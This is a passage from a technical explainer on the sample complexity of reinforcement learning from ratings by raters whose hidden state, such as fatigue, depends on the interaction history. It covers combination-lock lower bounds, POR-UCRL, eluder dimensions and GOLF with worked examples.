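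This can happen even when the rater's hidden state is simple. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) builds a similar lock with only two hidden states, good and bad. The learner starts in the good state, and one wrong action moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) uses four hidden states and two possible observations, and proves that getting within 1/4 of the best policy at least half the time takes on the order of A^{H−1} episodes, so no method improves on brute-force search. These problems are hard because nothing the learner sees before the end depends on whether it is still on the right path. If it received a signal after each dial, it could solve the lock one dial at a time.

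Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless policy takes just as many episodes. The best policy for the lock is already memoryless, because each action depends only on which dial comes next, and there are still A^H memoryless policies to search.

### Why more computing power does not help

The lower bound is information-theoretic. It comes from the limit on how much the learner can learn from the feedback, so it holds for any algorithm, even one with unlimited computation between episodes. To get by with fewer samples, the learner needs either more informative feedback or some prior knowledge of how the rewards on different histories are related.

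Replacing the raters with a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. A developer can easily query a reward model millions of times, but first has to train it on human labels. If the raters behaved like a combination lock, collecting enough labels to learn the rewards would require the same exponential search.

Real raters are unlikely to behave this way. Most would give some credit to a session that was nearly right, and their approval after one sequence would be evidence about similar ones. The lock is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how many ratings a particular product will need. But a guarantee that assumes nothing about the rater has to hold for every possible reward function, including the lock, so it requires exponentially many ratings.

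### Neural networks that read the whole history

Modern language models take all the text so far as input, but they don't store a separate number for each possible text, so training on one conversation changes their predictions about others. Whether this reduces the exponential number of ratings needed depends on the function class, the set of functions the network can represent.

A learner can need exponentially many episodes even when its function class contains the correct function. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the learner a list of A^H candidate functions, one for each possible combination, and guarantee that one of them is correct. In ordinary prediction problems, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 14 for a million candidates. On the lock, the learner still needs about A^H/ε² episodes, because trying a sequence tests only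 the candidate for that combination and leaves the rest almost as plausible as before. A network that can represent every possible lock, with no bias toward any of them, requires the same search.

The network can avoid needing exponentially many samples only if its function class rules out most of these possibilities or lets it generalize from one history to many others. Researchers have studied several ways to build in such structure.

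One is to describe a trajectory by a limited number of features. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, consider a learner that receives one yes-or-no label at the end of each episode. The probability of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\tau)=\sigma\big(w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big),$$

where φ(τ) is a known list of d features of the trajectory τ, and w is an unknown list of weights. The reward depends on the whole trajectory, and the best policy may need memory. Even so, regret grows like √T and only polynomially with S, A, H and d, although the bound also has a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. Finding the policy to play in each episode may still take a lot of computation, which is a separate cost from the number of ratings.

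The simplest features record which state and action occurred at each step. With 5 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 200 weights to learn instead of 10^13 unrelated rewards. But each answer then adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the answers before it, so these features cannot represent a reader who values long answers less as they tire. That would require adding features for the interaction between earlier answers and the current one.

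Another approach is to keep only the recent history. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which the last m steps reveal the hidden state. The number of samples needed is then exponential in m rather than H. With 20 state-action pairs and a memory of three steps, there are 8,000 possible recent histories, however long the session lasts.

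The fatigue example does not satisfy this condition. Suppose one session opens with a long answer and another with a short one, and both continue long, short, long, short, long. The first reader ends at fatigue level 2 and the second at level 1, even though their last five answers were identical. The difference would persist however long the alternation continued, so a window of recent answers would have to reach back to the start of the session to tell the two readers apart.

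Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, keep a fading record of everything instead. With y_t for the latest observation, written as a list of numbers, their memory trace is

$$z_t=\lambda z_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)y_t,$$

where λ is between 0 and 1 and controls how slowly the past fades. Under mild conditions, two different finite histories never produce the same trace, so the trace loses no information. The saving comes from considering only functions of the trace that are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the trace cannot change the output by much.

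A maze with a corridor of length k shows the difference between windows and traces as memory. A sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end, so a window has to include the whole corridor. The complexity of a class of functions is measured here by the logarithm of its covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. For arbitrary functions of the window, complexity grows like |Y|^k, where |Y| is the number of possible observations. For smooth functions of the trace, it grows no faster than k^{|Y|−1}, which is polynomial because |Y| stays the same as the corridor gets longer. The theorem is about estimating the value of a fixed policy from recorded data, which is easier than exploration, but traces also outperformed windows in long corridors in experiments where the agent had to learn how to act.

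When λ is below 1/2, older observations fade so fast that the trace's guarantees are no better than those for a window. Smoothness also assumes that similar histories leave a rater in a similar condition. That is plausible for fatigue, but the combination lock violates it. The traces of all A^H sequences lie in a space whose dimension does not grow with H, so some of them are extremely close together. Only an exponentially steep function could assign one of those sequences a higher reward than its neighbours.

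## Decoding the rater's state from the interaction

We can relate the rewards on different histories by assuming smoothness, or by assuming that a history affects the rater only through the state it leaves them in. Under the second assumption, two conversations that leave a rater equally tired lead to the same judgement of the next answer. Kausik and colleagues build their theory on this assumption. An unknown function, the decoder, maps the history to the rater's hidden state. The learner starts with a known class of possible decoders and uses feedback to narrow it down.

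### A decision process with a hidden rater

Their model is a decision process with partially observed reward-states, or PORMDP, and they call learning in it PORRL. It has the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the fatigue example |
|---|---|---|
| S, A | Observed states and actions | One state, because the example has no prompts; two actions, long and short |
| ℙ | Probability of each next observed state, given the current state and action | Nothing to learn |
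| U | Internal states, which the learner never sees | Fatigue levels 0 to 3 |
| w | Generator of internal states | Up one after a long answer, down one after a short one |
| r | Reward, given the observed state, internal state and action | 1 − u/3 for a long answer, 1/2 for a short one |
| H_p | The p steps at which reward and feedback occur | All four steps, so p = 4 |
| O, e | Possible feedback, and its distribution given the reward | A thumbs-up with probability equal to the reward |

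The last row adds an assumption about the feedback to the running example. In general, the average label at step h is σ_h(r_h), where σ_h is a function, such as the logistic, that turns rewards into probabilities.

The generator can use the whole past. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of hidden states, the next hidden state by contrast depends only on the current one and the action, so existing results on POMDPs do not apply here.

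The value of a policy is the average of the rewards at the feedback steps,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_p} r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Steps without feedback contribute nothing, so if the rater scores only the last answer, the assistant gets no separate credit in the model for the earlier ones.

Several older models are special cases of the PORMDP. With a single internal state, it is an ordinary decision process. If the internal state is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, it is the once-per-episode model of Chatterji and colleagues from the previous section. The framework also covers raters who mark individual steps of a mathematical argument.

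### Averaging out what the learner cannot see

The learner never sees the internal states, so it cannot estimate the generator w directly. Lemma 1 of the paper, the averaging result from the previous section, lets it replace w with g_h(τ[h]), the distribution of the internal state at step h given τ[h], the observed states and actions up to that step. That history already fixes s_h and a_h, so only the internal state u is uncertain, and the average reward at step h is

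$$\sum_{u} g_h(u\mid\tau[h])\;r_h(s_h,u,a_h).$$

Adding this up over the feedback steps and averaging over trajectories gives the value of any policy that chooses actions based on the observed history.

Suppose a long answer tires the reader only half the time. After one long answer, g assigns probability 1/2 to each of u = 0 and u = 1, so a second long answer earns 5/6 on average.

The lemma is about rewards, but the learner sees only labels. If σ_h is curved, the average label does not determine the average reward. For example, if σ_h is logistic and the reward after some history is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average label is about 0.74. That label corresponds to a reward of 1.05, but the true average is 2. The policies in the lemma also do not use ratings from earlier in the episode, which could have contained information about the reader's actual state.

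### Assuming a deterministic decoder

Both problems disappear if the history determines the internal state exactly. Assumption 1, on which the paper's algorithms rely, has these parts:

- The internal state is a deterministic but unknown function g_h of the history, and g_h belongs to a known class of decoders.
- The true reward function and the true transition probabilities also belong to known classes, and no reward is larger than B in absolute value.
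- Each label is 0 or 1, and its distribution depends only on the reward.
- The curve σ_h is never too steep or too flat, so a small change in either the reward or the label probability means a limited change in the other.

The first part of the assumption excludes people who arrive tired in ways the conversation does not reveal. According to Kausik and colleagues, all their examples of earlier models satisfy the assumption.

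The decoder and the reward function then combine into one function of the history,

$$f_h(\tau[h])=r_h\big(s_h,\,g_h(\tau[h-1]),\,a_h\big).$$

In the fatigue example, the true decoder maps "long, short, long" to u = 1, and the reward function gives a long fourth answer 2/3 when u = 1. So f_4 assigns 2/3 to the sequence "long, short, long, long". The class F_h contains every function formed by combining an allowed decoder with an allowed reward function.

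The learner searches for f without having to separate its two ingredients, and it usually can't separate them. If a decoder tracks energy, 3 − u, instead of fatigue, u, and a long answer's rating is a third of the reader's energy, the predicted ratings are the same. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the decoder has found the psychological variable the researcher intended. The assistant can choose good answers without that variable, but anyone who wanted to read the decoder's output as a measure of fatigue would need separate evidence.

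### How POR-UCRL learns

The paper's main algorithm is POR-UCRL, which adapts an older method for ordinary decision processes. It begins each episode by fitting the reward function to all earlier feedback by least squares:

$$\hat f_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_h}\sum_{i}\big(\sigma_h(f(\tau_i[h]))-o_h^{\,i}\big)^2,$$

where τ_i[h] is the first h steps of episode i and o_h^i is the label the rater gave at step h. There is a separate fit for each feedback step.

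The best fit could be wrong, so the algorithm keeps every function that makes similar predictions on the histories seen so far. This confidence set is

$$\mathcal{C}_h=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}_h:\ \sum_i\big(\sigma_h(f(\tau_i[h]))-\sigma_h(\hat f_h(\tau_i[h]))\big)^2\le\beta_h\Big\}.$$

The threshold β_h is just large enough that, with high probability, the true function stays in the set throughout learning. Larger function classes need a larger threshold because more functions can match the data by chance.

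For the transitions, the algorithm uses only the current state and action. It estimates the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a as the fraction of times this happened:

$$\hat{\mathbb{P}}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

It then keeps all transition probabilities within a certain distance of this estimate. That distance shrinks roughly like √(S/N(s,a)). Pooling the data this way avoids learning what happens next separately for each history.

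Finally, the algorithm chooses a policy optimistically. It picks the combination of a policy, a reward function in the confidence set and plausible transition probabilities that has the highest predicted value. It runs that policy for one episode, adds the new labels to its data and starts again.

Optimism works because the true model is among the candidates, so the highest predicted value is at least the true value of the best policy. The loss in an episode is then at most the gap between the predicted value and the chosen policy's true value. A large gap means the chosen model is wrong about histories the policy is likely to visit. The labels from those histories are evidence against the model, so large gaps cannot continue indefinitely.

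### The regret bound

With high probability, the regret of POR-UCRL after T episodes is at most of order

$$pS\sqrt{AHT}\;+\;\sqrt{T}\,\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_p}\big(d_{C,h}\,d_{E,h}\big)^{1/2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions. Here S and A are the numbers of observed states and actions, H is the horizon and p is the number of feedback steps. With 5 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and one rating at the end, this term is about 32√T. The second term is the cost of learning the rewards. The quantity d_{E,h} is the eluder dimension of F_h, and d_{C,h} is the logarithm of its covering number.

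The corresponding sample complexity is of order

$$\frac{p^2HS^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{p^2\,d_E\,d_C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where d_E and d_C are the largest values over the feedback steps. To get this guarantee, the learner outputs one of the policies it has played, picked at random. In the example with 5 states and one rating, the transition part comes to 1,000/ε², or 100,000 episodes for ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithms. There are about 10^13 histories in the same problem.

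The first term is harder to interpret for a language model. If each action is one token and the state is the text so far, S is the number of possible texts, which is enormous. But within a single answer the learner already knows the transitions, because each new state is the old text plus the chosen token. Kausik and colleagues show that known transitions reduce the first term to Bp√T, where B is the limit on the size of a reward. The difficulty is then in the reward term. If a user writes the next message, the transitions are unknown again. For that case, the paper gives a version of the result that replaces S and A with complexity measures of a class of transition models.

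### Covering numbers and the eluder dimension

The covering number, which the previous section used to compare windows with traces, depends on how close the approximation has to be. POR-UCRL's bound requires every function in the class to be within 1/T of one of the approximating functions on every input. The logarithm of the covering number measures how hard it is to identify the right function from noisy labels and determines the size of the threshold β_h.

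The eluder dimension measures how often the learner can meet an input on which its remaining candidates disagree. Take a sequence of inputs x_1, …, x_k and a new input x. The new input is ε-independent of the others if the class contains two functions f and f′ that nearly agree on the earlier inputs but not on the new one:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad |f(x)-f'(x)|>\varepsilon.$$

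The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each is independent of those before it, with independence measured at a single scale no smaller than ε. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) describe it informally as the largest number of adversarially chosen points one must observe before one can accurately predict the value at any other point.

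The logarithm of the covering number and the eluder dimension can differ greatly. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), one of the works that introduced the eluder dimension, discusses a class of n functions on n options, each of which assigns 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest. The logarithm of the covering number is only log n, but the eluder dimension is n because, as with the combination lock, any untried option could be the one assigned 1. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) also treats the eluder dimension as a separate measure of how hard exploration is, even for finite classes.

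For rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, both measures are roughly proportional to d. The reward term is then about d√T for one rating per episode. The logarithms are not always small, however. The bound in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) has the form

$$3d\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\Big(3+3\Big(\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\Big)+1,$$

where C limits the size of the weights. With C = 1 and ε = 0.001, this is about 77 for each feature.

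### A hundred theories of fatigue

Suppose the developer of the assistant in the fatigue example doesn't know how quickly readers tire. The developer considers five possible sizes for the increase in fatigue after a long answer, four for the decrease after a short one, and five for how much each unit of fatigue reduces the value of a long answer. That makes 100 candidate pairs of decoder and reward function, and we can assume that the true pair is one of them.

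The covering number is at most 100, so its natural logarithm is at most about 4.6. The eluder dimension is at most 4,950, the number of pairs among 100 candidates. Each independent input in the sequence requires a pair of candidates that nearly agreed on the earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on this one. The pair's total disagreement is then too large for it to meet this condition again.

Li and colleagues note that the limit based on pairs can be tight. They also use a narrower definition that compares each candidate only with the true function, which lowers the limit to 99. They consider this definition sufficient for every application in the literature.

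An even tighter limit applies to short sessions. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows that the eluder dimension cannot exceed the number of possible inputs, which is only 2 at the first answer, 4 at the second, 8 at the third and 16 at the fourth, however many theories the developer considers.

The choice of limit greatly affects the guarantee. With a limit of 4,950 at every step, each of the four reward terms is about 151, and together they add about 604√T to the regret bound. Even the worst policy loses only 1.17 per session, so this part of the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1.17T only after about 270,000 sessions. With limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the four terms add up to 22√T, which improves on the trivial limit after about 350 sessions. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing the two choices.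 In a session of 30 answers, there are about a billion possible inputs at the last step, so the limit based on candidates is much better.

### Bonuses in place of confidence sets

POR-UCRL has to search over many reward functions and transition models at once. The paper's second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, keeps just one estimate of each and adds a bonus for uncertainty. For a history τ[h], the reward bonus is the largest disagreement left in the confidence set:

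$$\gamma_h(\tau[h])=\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal{C}_h}\big(f(\tau[h])-f'(\tau[h])\big).$$

A policy's bonus is the average of these disagreements over the trajectories it would produce, plus a term for state-action pairs that the learner has seldom tried. The algorithm runs the policy with the highest estimated value plus bonus. It still uses confidence sets, but only to compute the bonus. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the disagreement has a simple formula.

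The hard part is proving that the bonus is large enough for every history-dependent policy at once. The usual method, a union bound, adds up the probability of error over all policies. It fails here because the resulting bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and this logarithm is exponential in H, as shown in the previous section.

Kausik and colleagues avoid this by proving that the reward estimate is accurate on every trajectory segment. The value of a policy is an average over trajectories, so if the error for each trajectory is within its bonus, the error for every policy is too. With 5 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the logarithm of the number of trajectories is only about 30. For errors in the transitions, they use an inequality that Chatterji and colleagues proved, which also holds for all policies at once.

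The regret of POR-UCBVI is at most of order

$$\Big(p\big(H\sqrt{SA}+S\sqrt{HA}\big)+\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_p}\sqrt{d_{E,h}(d_{C,h}+H)}\Big)\sqrt{T}.$$

The extra H next to d_{C,h} comes from covering all trajectories. The POR-UCBVI bound is never better than the one for POR-UCRL. In the example with 5 states and a single rating, the transition term rises from about 32√T to 76√T. However, POR-UCBVI may be easier to run.

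### Comparison with earlier bounds

Before this work, theorists had mostly studied ratings of whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) models the score as a noisy sum of the rewards for each step. If the learner knows the transitions, regret after K episodes is at most of order SAH√K. This model can't represent rater fatigue, because it gives an answer the same expected reward whatever came before it.

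Chatterji and colleagues allowed the whole trajectory to affect the label. Their regret bound is of order

$$\Big(H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big)\sqrt{T},$$

where d is the number of features, B here limits the size of the weights and κ is large when the logistic curve is nearly flat. POR-UCRL applies to the same setting with p = 1 and both dimensions roughly equal to d. In the example with 5 states, the transition term falls from about 273 to 32. With 10 features, the factor that depends on d falls from about 3,160 to 10.

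The comparison is slightly too favourable to POR-UCRL, because the short form of its bound leaves out a slope factor, κ. If the reward is the weighted sum itself, the full bound multiplies the reward term by κ, whereas the older bound has √κ. For rewards between −5 and 5 on a logistic curve, κ is about 150 and its square root about 12. The newer bound is still much smaller with 10 features, but the older one can be smaller when rewards are very large and there are few features. Some dependence of this kind may be unavoidable, since *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) proves that, in a closely related setting, regret under yes-or-no labels must contain an exponential factor.

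There are also earlier results for comparisons. *Dueling RL* (2021) studies preferences between trajectories whose scores are linear in known features, which is another special case of a PORMDP. The P-OMLE algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) allows general reward classes. It asks the rater to compare each new trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, and keeps all models whose likelihood is close to the best. According to Kausik and colleagues, it needs on the order of

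$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2d_E\,d_C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, against HS²A/ε² + d_E d_C/ε² ratings for POR-UCRL with one rating per episode. At 10 steps, the first part is 10 times smaller and the second 100 times smaller. But a rating and a comparison are different amounts of work for the rater, and the figure for POR-UCRL leaves out a factor of B². If the final reward can be as large as H, that factor is H², so part of the saving may come from how the two papers scale rewards.

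### Where the guarantees stop

Only the transition term is guaranteed to be polynomial in S, A and H. The reward term depends on the eluder dimension of the class of decoders and rewards, which can still be exponential. For the combination lock, Kausik and colleagues show that this dimension is at least A^h at step h, or about a million at the tenth dial if each dial has 4 positions. The bound holds even if the lock clicks after every correct digit, which would let a person open it one dial at a time.

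Neural networks can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension can be exponential in d for a weighted sum of d features followed by a rectifier, the common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. But they also describe a class of functions whose eluder dimension is exponentially smaller than the number of features needed to write it as a linear or similar model. So the theory covers some decoders that earlier results on linear features could not handle efficiently.

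A large eluder dimension does not prove that learning is slow, because the dimension is defined by the least helpful order of inputs. For example, a rater might become annoyed at the i-th long answer and stay annoyed, where i is unknown and between 1 and n, or might never become annoyed. Li and colleagues show that such threshold classes have dimension n. If the rater never becomes annoyed, a learner that tries one long answer, then two, then three could wrongly predict annoyance every time. A learner that started with n long answers would discover the rater's patience immediately if the labels had no noise.

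The proofs also depend on the class containing the truth. They no longer apply if the readers have a kind of fatigue that only a night's sleep removes and none of the 100 theories allows for it. The learner could then settle confidently on the least bad theory. A developer can make this less likely by adding more candidates, but that tends to raise both d_C and d_E.

The internal state also resets at the start of every episode, so the model can represent session-long fatigue only if the whole session counts as one episode. Longer episodes raise the bound on sample complexity. If there is a rating at every step (p = H) and the session grows from 10 items to 200, the transition part of the bound rises 8,000-fold for the same ε. If the developer instead keeps the loss per answer the same by accepting 20 times the loss per session, the transition part still rises 20-fold, and each session takes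 20 times as long.

All these guarantees concern the number of samples, not computing time. Choosing the optimistic policy requires searching over history-dependent policies, and even writing one down may require a separate entry for each of about (SA)^H histories. Chatterji and colleagues' main algorithm has the same difficulty. They found an efficient alternative for features that add up over the steps, under the further assumption that the learner can explore every feature, but its regret grows somewhat faster with the number of episodes. Kausik and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the algorithms would perform with real or simulated raters.

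POR-UCRL also wastes information when the same kind of fatigue affects every step. In the true model, a long answer raises fatigue by 1 and each unit of fatigue costs 1/3. Compare it with a rival theory, in which a long answer raises fatigue by 2, up to the same maximum of 3, and each unit costs 1/6. For four long answers in a row, the two predict these rewards:

| Answer | True model | Rival theory |
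|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1/2 |

The rival theory gives five sessions without a thumbs-up on the fourth answer a probability of only 1 in 32, so that outcome is strong evidence against it. Distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 1/2 on the third answer takes about 90 sessions, if the learner accepts a 5 per cent chance of error either way. But POR-UCRL keeps a separate confidence set for each step, so after rejecting the rival theory at the fourth answer, it still treats that theory as possible at the third.

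## Updating a compact state step by step

POR-UCRL treats each step separately, but a rater's condition usually changes in a more orderly way. Fatigue after four answers is the fatigue after three, adjusted for the fourth, and the same rule of adjustment applies all session. If u_h is the hidden state before the answer at step h, then

$$u_{h+1}=\delta(u_h,s_h,a_h),$$

where δ is an update rule. Theorists call such a state recursive. Recoverable fatigue in the handgrip experiments has this form, since each trial adds to the previous level or subtracts from it.

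Requiring a decoder to update its state recursively rules out most decoders. With four fatigue levels and two kinds of answer, an update rule is a table with eight entries, so there are 4^8, or 65,536, possible rules, however long the session lasts. A decoder without this restriction can assign any of the four levels to each of the 537 million histories that could precede a thirtieth answer. The natural logarithm of the number of possibilities is about 11 for recursive rules and about 744 million for unrestricted decoders.

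### Values and Bellman errors

A learner can account for how each action affects later rewards in a session by learning values instead of rewards. The value Q_h(x_h, a_h) is the total reward from taking action a_h after history x_h and making the best choices from then on. Suppose the assistant in the fatigue example has just given one long answer. A second long answer earns 2/3, and the best continuation earns another 7/6, so its value is about 1.83. A short answer earns 1/2, and the best continuation earns another 5/3, so its value is about 2.17. These values include the later reward lost by tiring the reader, so the assistant can simply choose the action with the higher value.

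Correct values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other. The value now must equal the expected reward plus the best value at the next step:

$$Q_h(x_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(x_{h+1},a')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation. The Bellman error of a candidate value function is the left side minus the right side. Consider a candidate that ignores fatigue and expects a reward of 1 from every long answer. If the assistant follows it and gives four long answers, the errors are as follows:

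| Answer | Predicted value | Reward | Predicted value at next step | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Third | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The errors add up to 2, the gap between the candidate's prediction of 4 and the 2 that the session earned. The same identity holds whenever the learner follows a candidate's own preferred actions. So a learner that drives the Bellman errors to zero also removes its overestimates.

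### How GOLF works

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) introduced the algorithm GOLF ("global optimism based on local fitting") in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*. They designed it for ordinary decision processes, and Kausik and colleagues apply it to raters by using the history as the state. GOLF is model-free, meaning it learns values directly, without separate models of the rewards and what happens next.

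GOLF starts with a class of candidates, each of which is a full set of value functions (Q_1, …, Q_H). In every episode, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total and takes the actions that this candidate rates highest. It then adds the session to its data and discards every candidate that fits the data badly at any step. The measure of fit at step h is

$$L_h(Q_h,Q_{h+1})=\sum\big(Q_h(x,a)-r-\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(x',a')\big)^2,$$

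where the sum runs over all sessions so far and x′ is the history after action a. A candidate stays if, at every step,

$$L_h(Q_h,Q_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h}L_h(g,Q_{h+1})+\beta.$$

The comparison with g corrects for chance. If a reader gives a thumbs-up two-thirds of the time, even the correct candidate has an average squared error of 2/9. The best-fitting g has about the same unavoidable error, so the difference between the two sides mostly reflects the candidate's Bellman error. The threshold β allows for the remaining random variation.

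In the fatigue example, GOLF would try the candidate from the table early, because it predicts a total of 4 and the best possible total is 3.17. The fourth long answer never gets a thumbs-up, so the candidate's squared error at step four grows by 1 per session until GOLF discards the whole candidate, including its value functions for the first three answers. This avoids the waste in POR-UCRL.

Jin and colleagues need two assumptions. The candidates must include the correct value function, and the comparison class G must include, for every candidate, the function on the right side of its Bellman equation. Without the second assumption, a wrong candidate could remain because nothing in G fits better. Neither assumption limits the number of states, so GOLF can treat every history as a separate state, and histories are Markovian by construction. As long as the candidates include the correct value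 function, the argument should therefore extend to a chatbot user whose mood affects the next message, a case that the pooling in POR-UCRL excludes.

Kausik and colleagues' proof treats each label as a noisy reading of the reward, which fits the running example, where the probability of a thumbs-up equals the reward. If a logistic curve related the two, the learner would first have to convert labels into rewards. *Eluder dimension* (2026) addresses a related weakness of the squared loss. It extends GOLF to other loss functions and uses a localised measure of complexity, which for logistic models keeps the slope factor κ out of the leading term of the regret bound.

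GOLF is mainly a tool for working out how many samples a problem requires. Jin and colleagues point out that, in general, no efficient computation can find the most optimistic candidate.

### Counting the surprises that remain

The regret proof for GOLF uses the same optimism argument as the one for POR-UCRL, so regret is at most the gap between the reward the chosen candidates predict and the reward their policies earn. By the identity in the table, that gap is the sum of the candidates' Bellman errors. GOLF discards any candidate with large errors on the sessions that earlier policies produced, so a chosen candidate can have a large error only if its policy leads to histories on which those sessions were uninformative.

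The Bellman-eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. Write μ for the distribution of histories and actions that a policy produces at step h, and φ for a candidate's Bellman error at that step. A new distribution μ is ε-independent of earlier ones μ_1, …, μ_n if some φ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[\varphi]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\varphi]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

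The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of those before it, measured at the step of the session where that length is greatest. It resembles the eluder dimension from the previous section but uses averages over a policy's sessions, which are easier to estimate than predictions for single histories when there are many histories. Jin and colleagues show that the dimension is small for almost every class of problems that theorists then knew how to learn efficiently.

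The definition nevertheless considers each step in isolation. It counts a possible surprise at step six even if the candidate responsible is already wrong about step one, where the learner could have caught it cheaply. Kausik and colleagues therefore count only the candidates that have passed the earlier steps. For a threshold α, let

$$\mathcal{Q}(\alpha,h)=\Big\{Q:\ \big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_l(Q)}[Q_l-\mathcal{T}_lQ_{l+1}]\big|\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } l\le h\Big\}.$$

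Here 𝒯_l Q_{l+1} is the right side of the Bellman equation, and μ_l(Q) is the distribution at step l when the learner follows Q. The history-aware Bellman-eluder dimension is

$$d_{\mathrm{HABE}}=\max_h\ \dim_{\mathrm{DE}}\big(\Phi_h,\mathcal{D}_h,\varepsilon\big),$$

where Φ_h contains the Bellman errors at step h of the candidates in 𝒬(α, h − 1), 𝒟_h contains the distributions that those candidates' policies produce, and dim_DE is the length of the longest independent sequence. In words, it measures how hard it is to reduce the error at one step once the errors at all earlier steps are small.

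With this dimension, the regret of GOLF is at most of order

$$pH\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{HABE}}\,d_C\,T},$$

where p is the number of steps with feedback and d_C is the logarithm of the covering number of the value functions, including those in G. The sample complexity is of order p²H²·d_HABE·d_C/ε².

This short form leaves out a start-up cost. Before the bound for step h applies, GOLF has to get through the candidates with large errors at earlier steps, and this adds up to

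$$Bp\Big(\frac{B^2p^2\beta}{\alpha^2}+1\Big)\sum_{l<h}d_l(\alpha)$$

to the regret, where B limits the size of a reward and d_l(α) is the dimension at step l. Apart from logarithms, the cost doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but it does grow like 1/α² as the threshold shrinks. A larger α reduces the start-up cost and lets more wrong candidates through to later steps, which can raise d_HABE. Developers don't have to choose α, because it appears only in the analysis and the algorithm runs the same way whatever its value.

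### A lock that clicks

Kausik and colleagues illustrate the difference with the combination lock, this time with dense feedback. After each digit, the lock clicks with probability q if every digit so far is correct, and each click earns a reward of 1. After a wrong digit, the lock stays silent for the rest of the episode. With six digits and ten options for each, there are a million combinations.

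Each candidate value function corresponds to one combination. When the learner plays that combination, the candidate's Bellman error at digit h is q if any of the first h digits is wrong, and 0 otherwise. When α is below q, a candidate can pass the first h − 1 steps only if its first h − 1 digits are correct. That leaves ten possibilities for the next digit, so d_HABE is 10.

The older measures include candidates that have already gone wrong:

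| Measure | Formula for the lock | Ten options, six digits |
|---|---|---|
| History-aware Bellman-eluder dimension | A | 10 |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | at least A^H − 2 | at least 999,998 |
| Eluder dimension of the rewards at the last digit | at least A^H | at least 1,000,000 |

Replacing 999,998 with 10 reduces the bound on sample complexity by a factor of about 100,000. If α is q or more, every candidate passes every step and the advantage disappears. It also disappears if the lock clicks only at the end, because the Bellman errors are then zero until the last digit.

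A person would open the clicking lock by trying the ten options for the first digit until one clicks, then moving on to the second. This means trying at most 60 settings, but each may need several attempts because the clicks are faint. With q = 0.2, a person who tries each setting up to 22 times has less than a 5 per cent chance of missing any of the six correct digits. The search takes at most 1,320 episodes.

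The guarantee for GOLF is much looser. With the same q and ignoring constants, the start-up calculation allows about 125,000 episodes with a large error at a single digit, whereas the direct search needs at most 220. The theorem shows that the number of episodes grows polynomially with the length of the lock, but it is of little use for planning how many ratings to buy.

GOLF is the same algorithm under the old analysis and the new one, so the old exponential bound did not show that it was slow. Kausik and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension in POR-UCRL's bound is exponential for the clicking lock. They conclude that POR-UCRL cannot adapt to the lock, but the bound does not establish this. POR-UCRL would probably also open the lock one digit at a time. Once a first digit has failed often enough, every combination that starts with it can produce at most five of the six clicks, so the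 algorithm's optimism leads it to try combinations with an untried first digit. The same reasoning then applies to the second digit.

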